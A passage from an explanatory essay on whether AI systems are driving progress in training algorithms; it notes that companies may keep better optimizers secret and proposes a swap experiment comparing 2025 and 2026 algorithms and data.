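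But those examples may not be representative. A company that found a much better optimizer would have good reason to keep it secret, and the published results from small budgets would look the same either way. So the lack of a famous new algorithm in 2026 is only weak evidence that none exists.

The companies could find out by repeating Patel and Han's experiment on their own models. They would train the same network with the 2025 learning algorithm on 2026 data and with the 2026 algorithm on 2025 data, using the same amount of computation each time. If the newer algorithm accounted for much of the gain, they could check their records to see whether a person or an AI system had proposed it.
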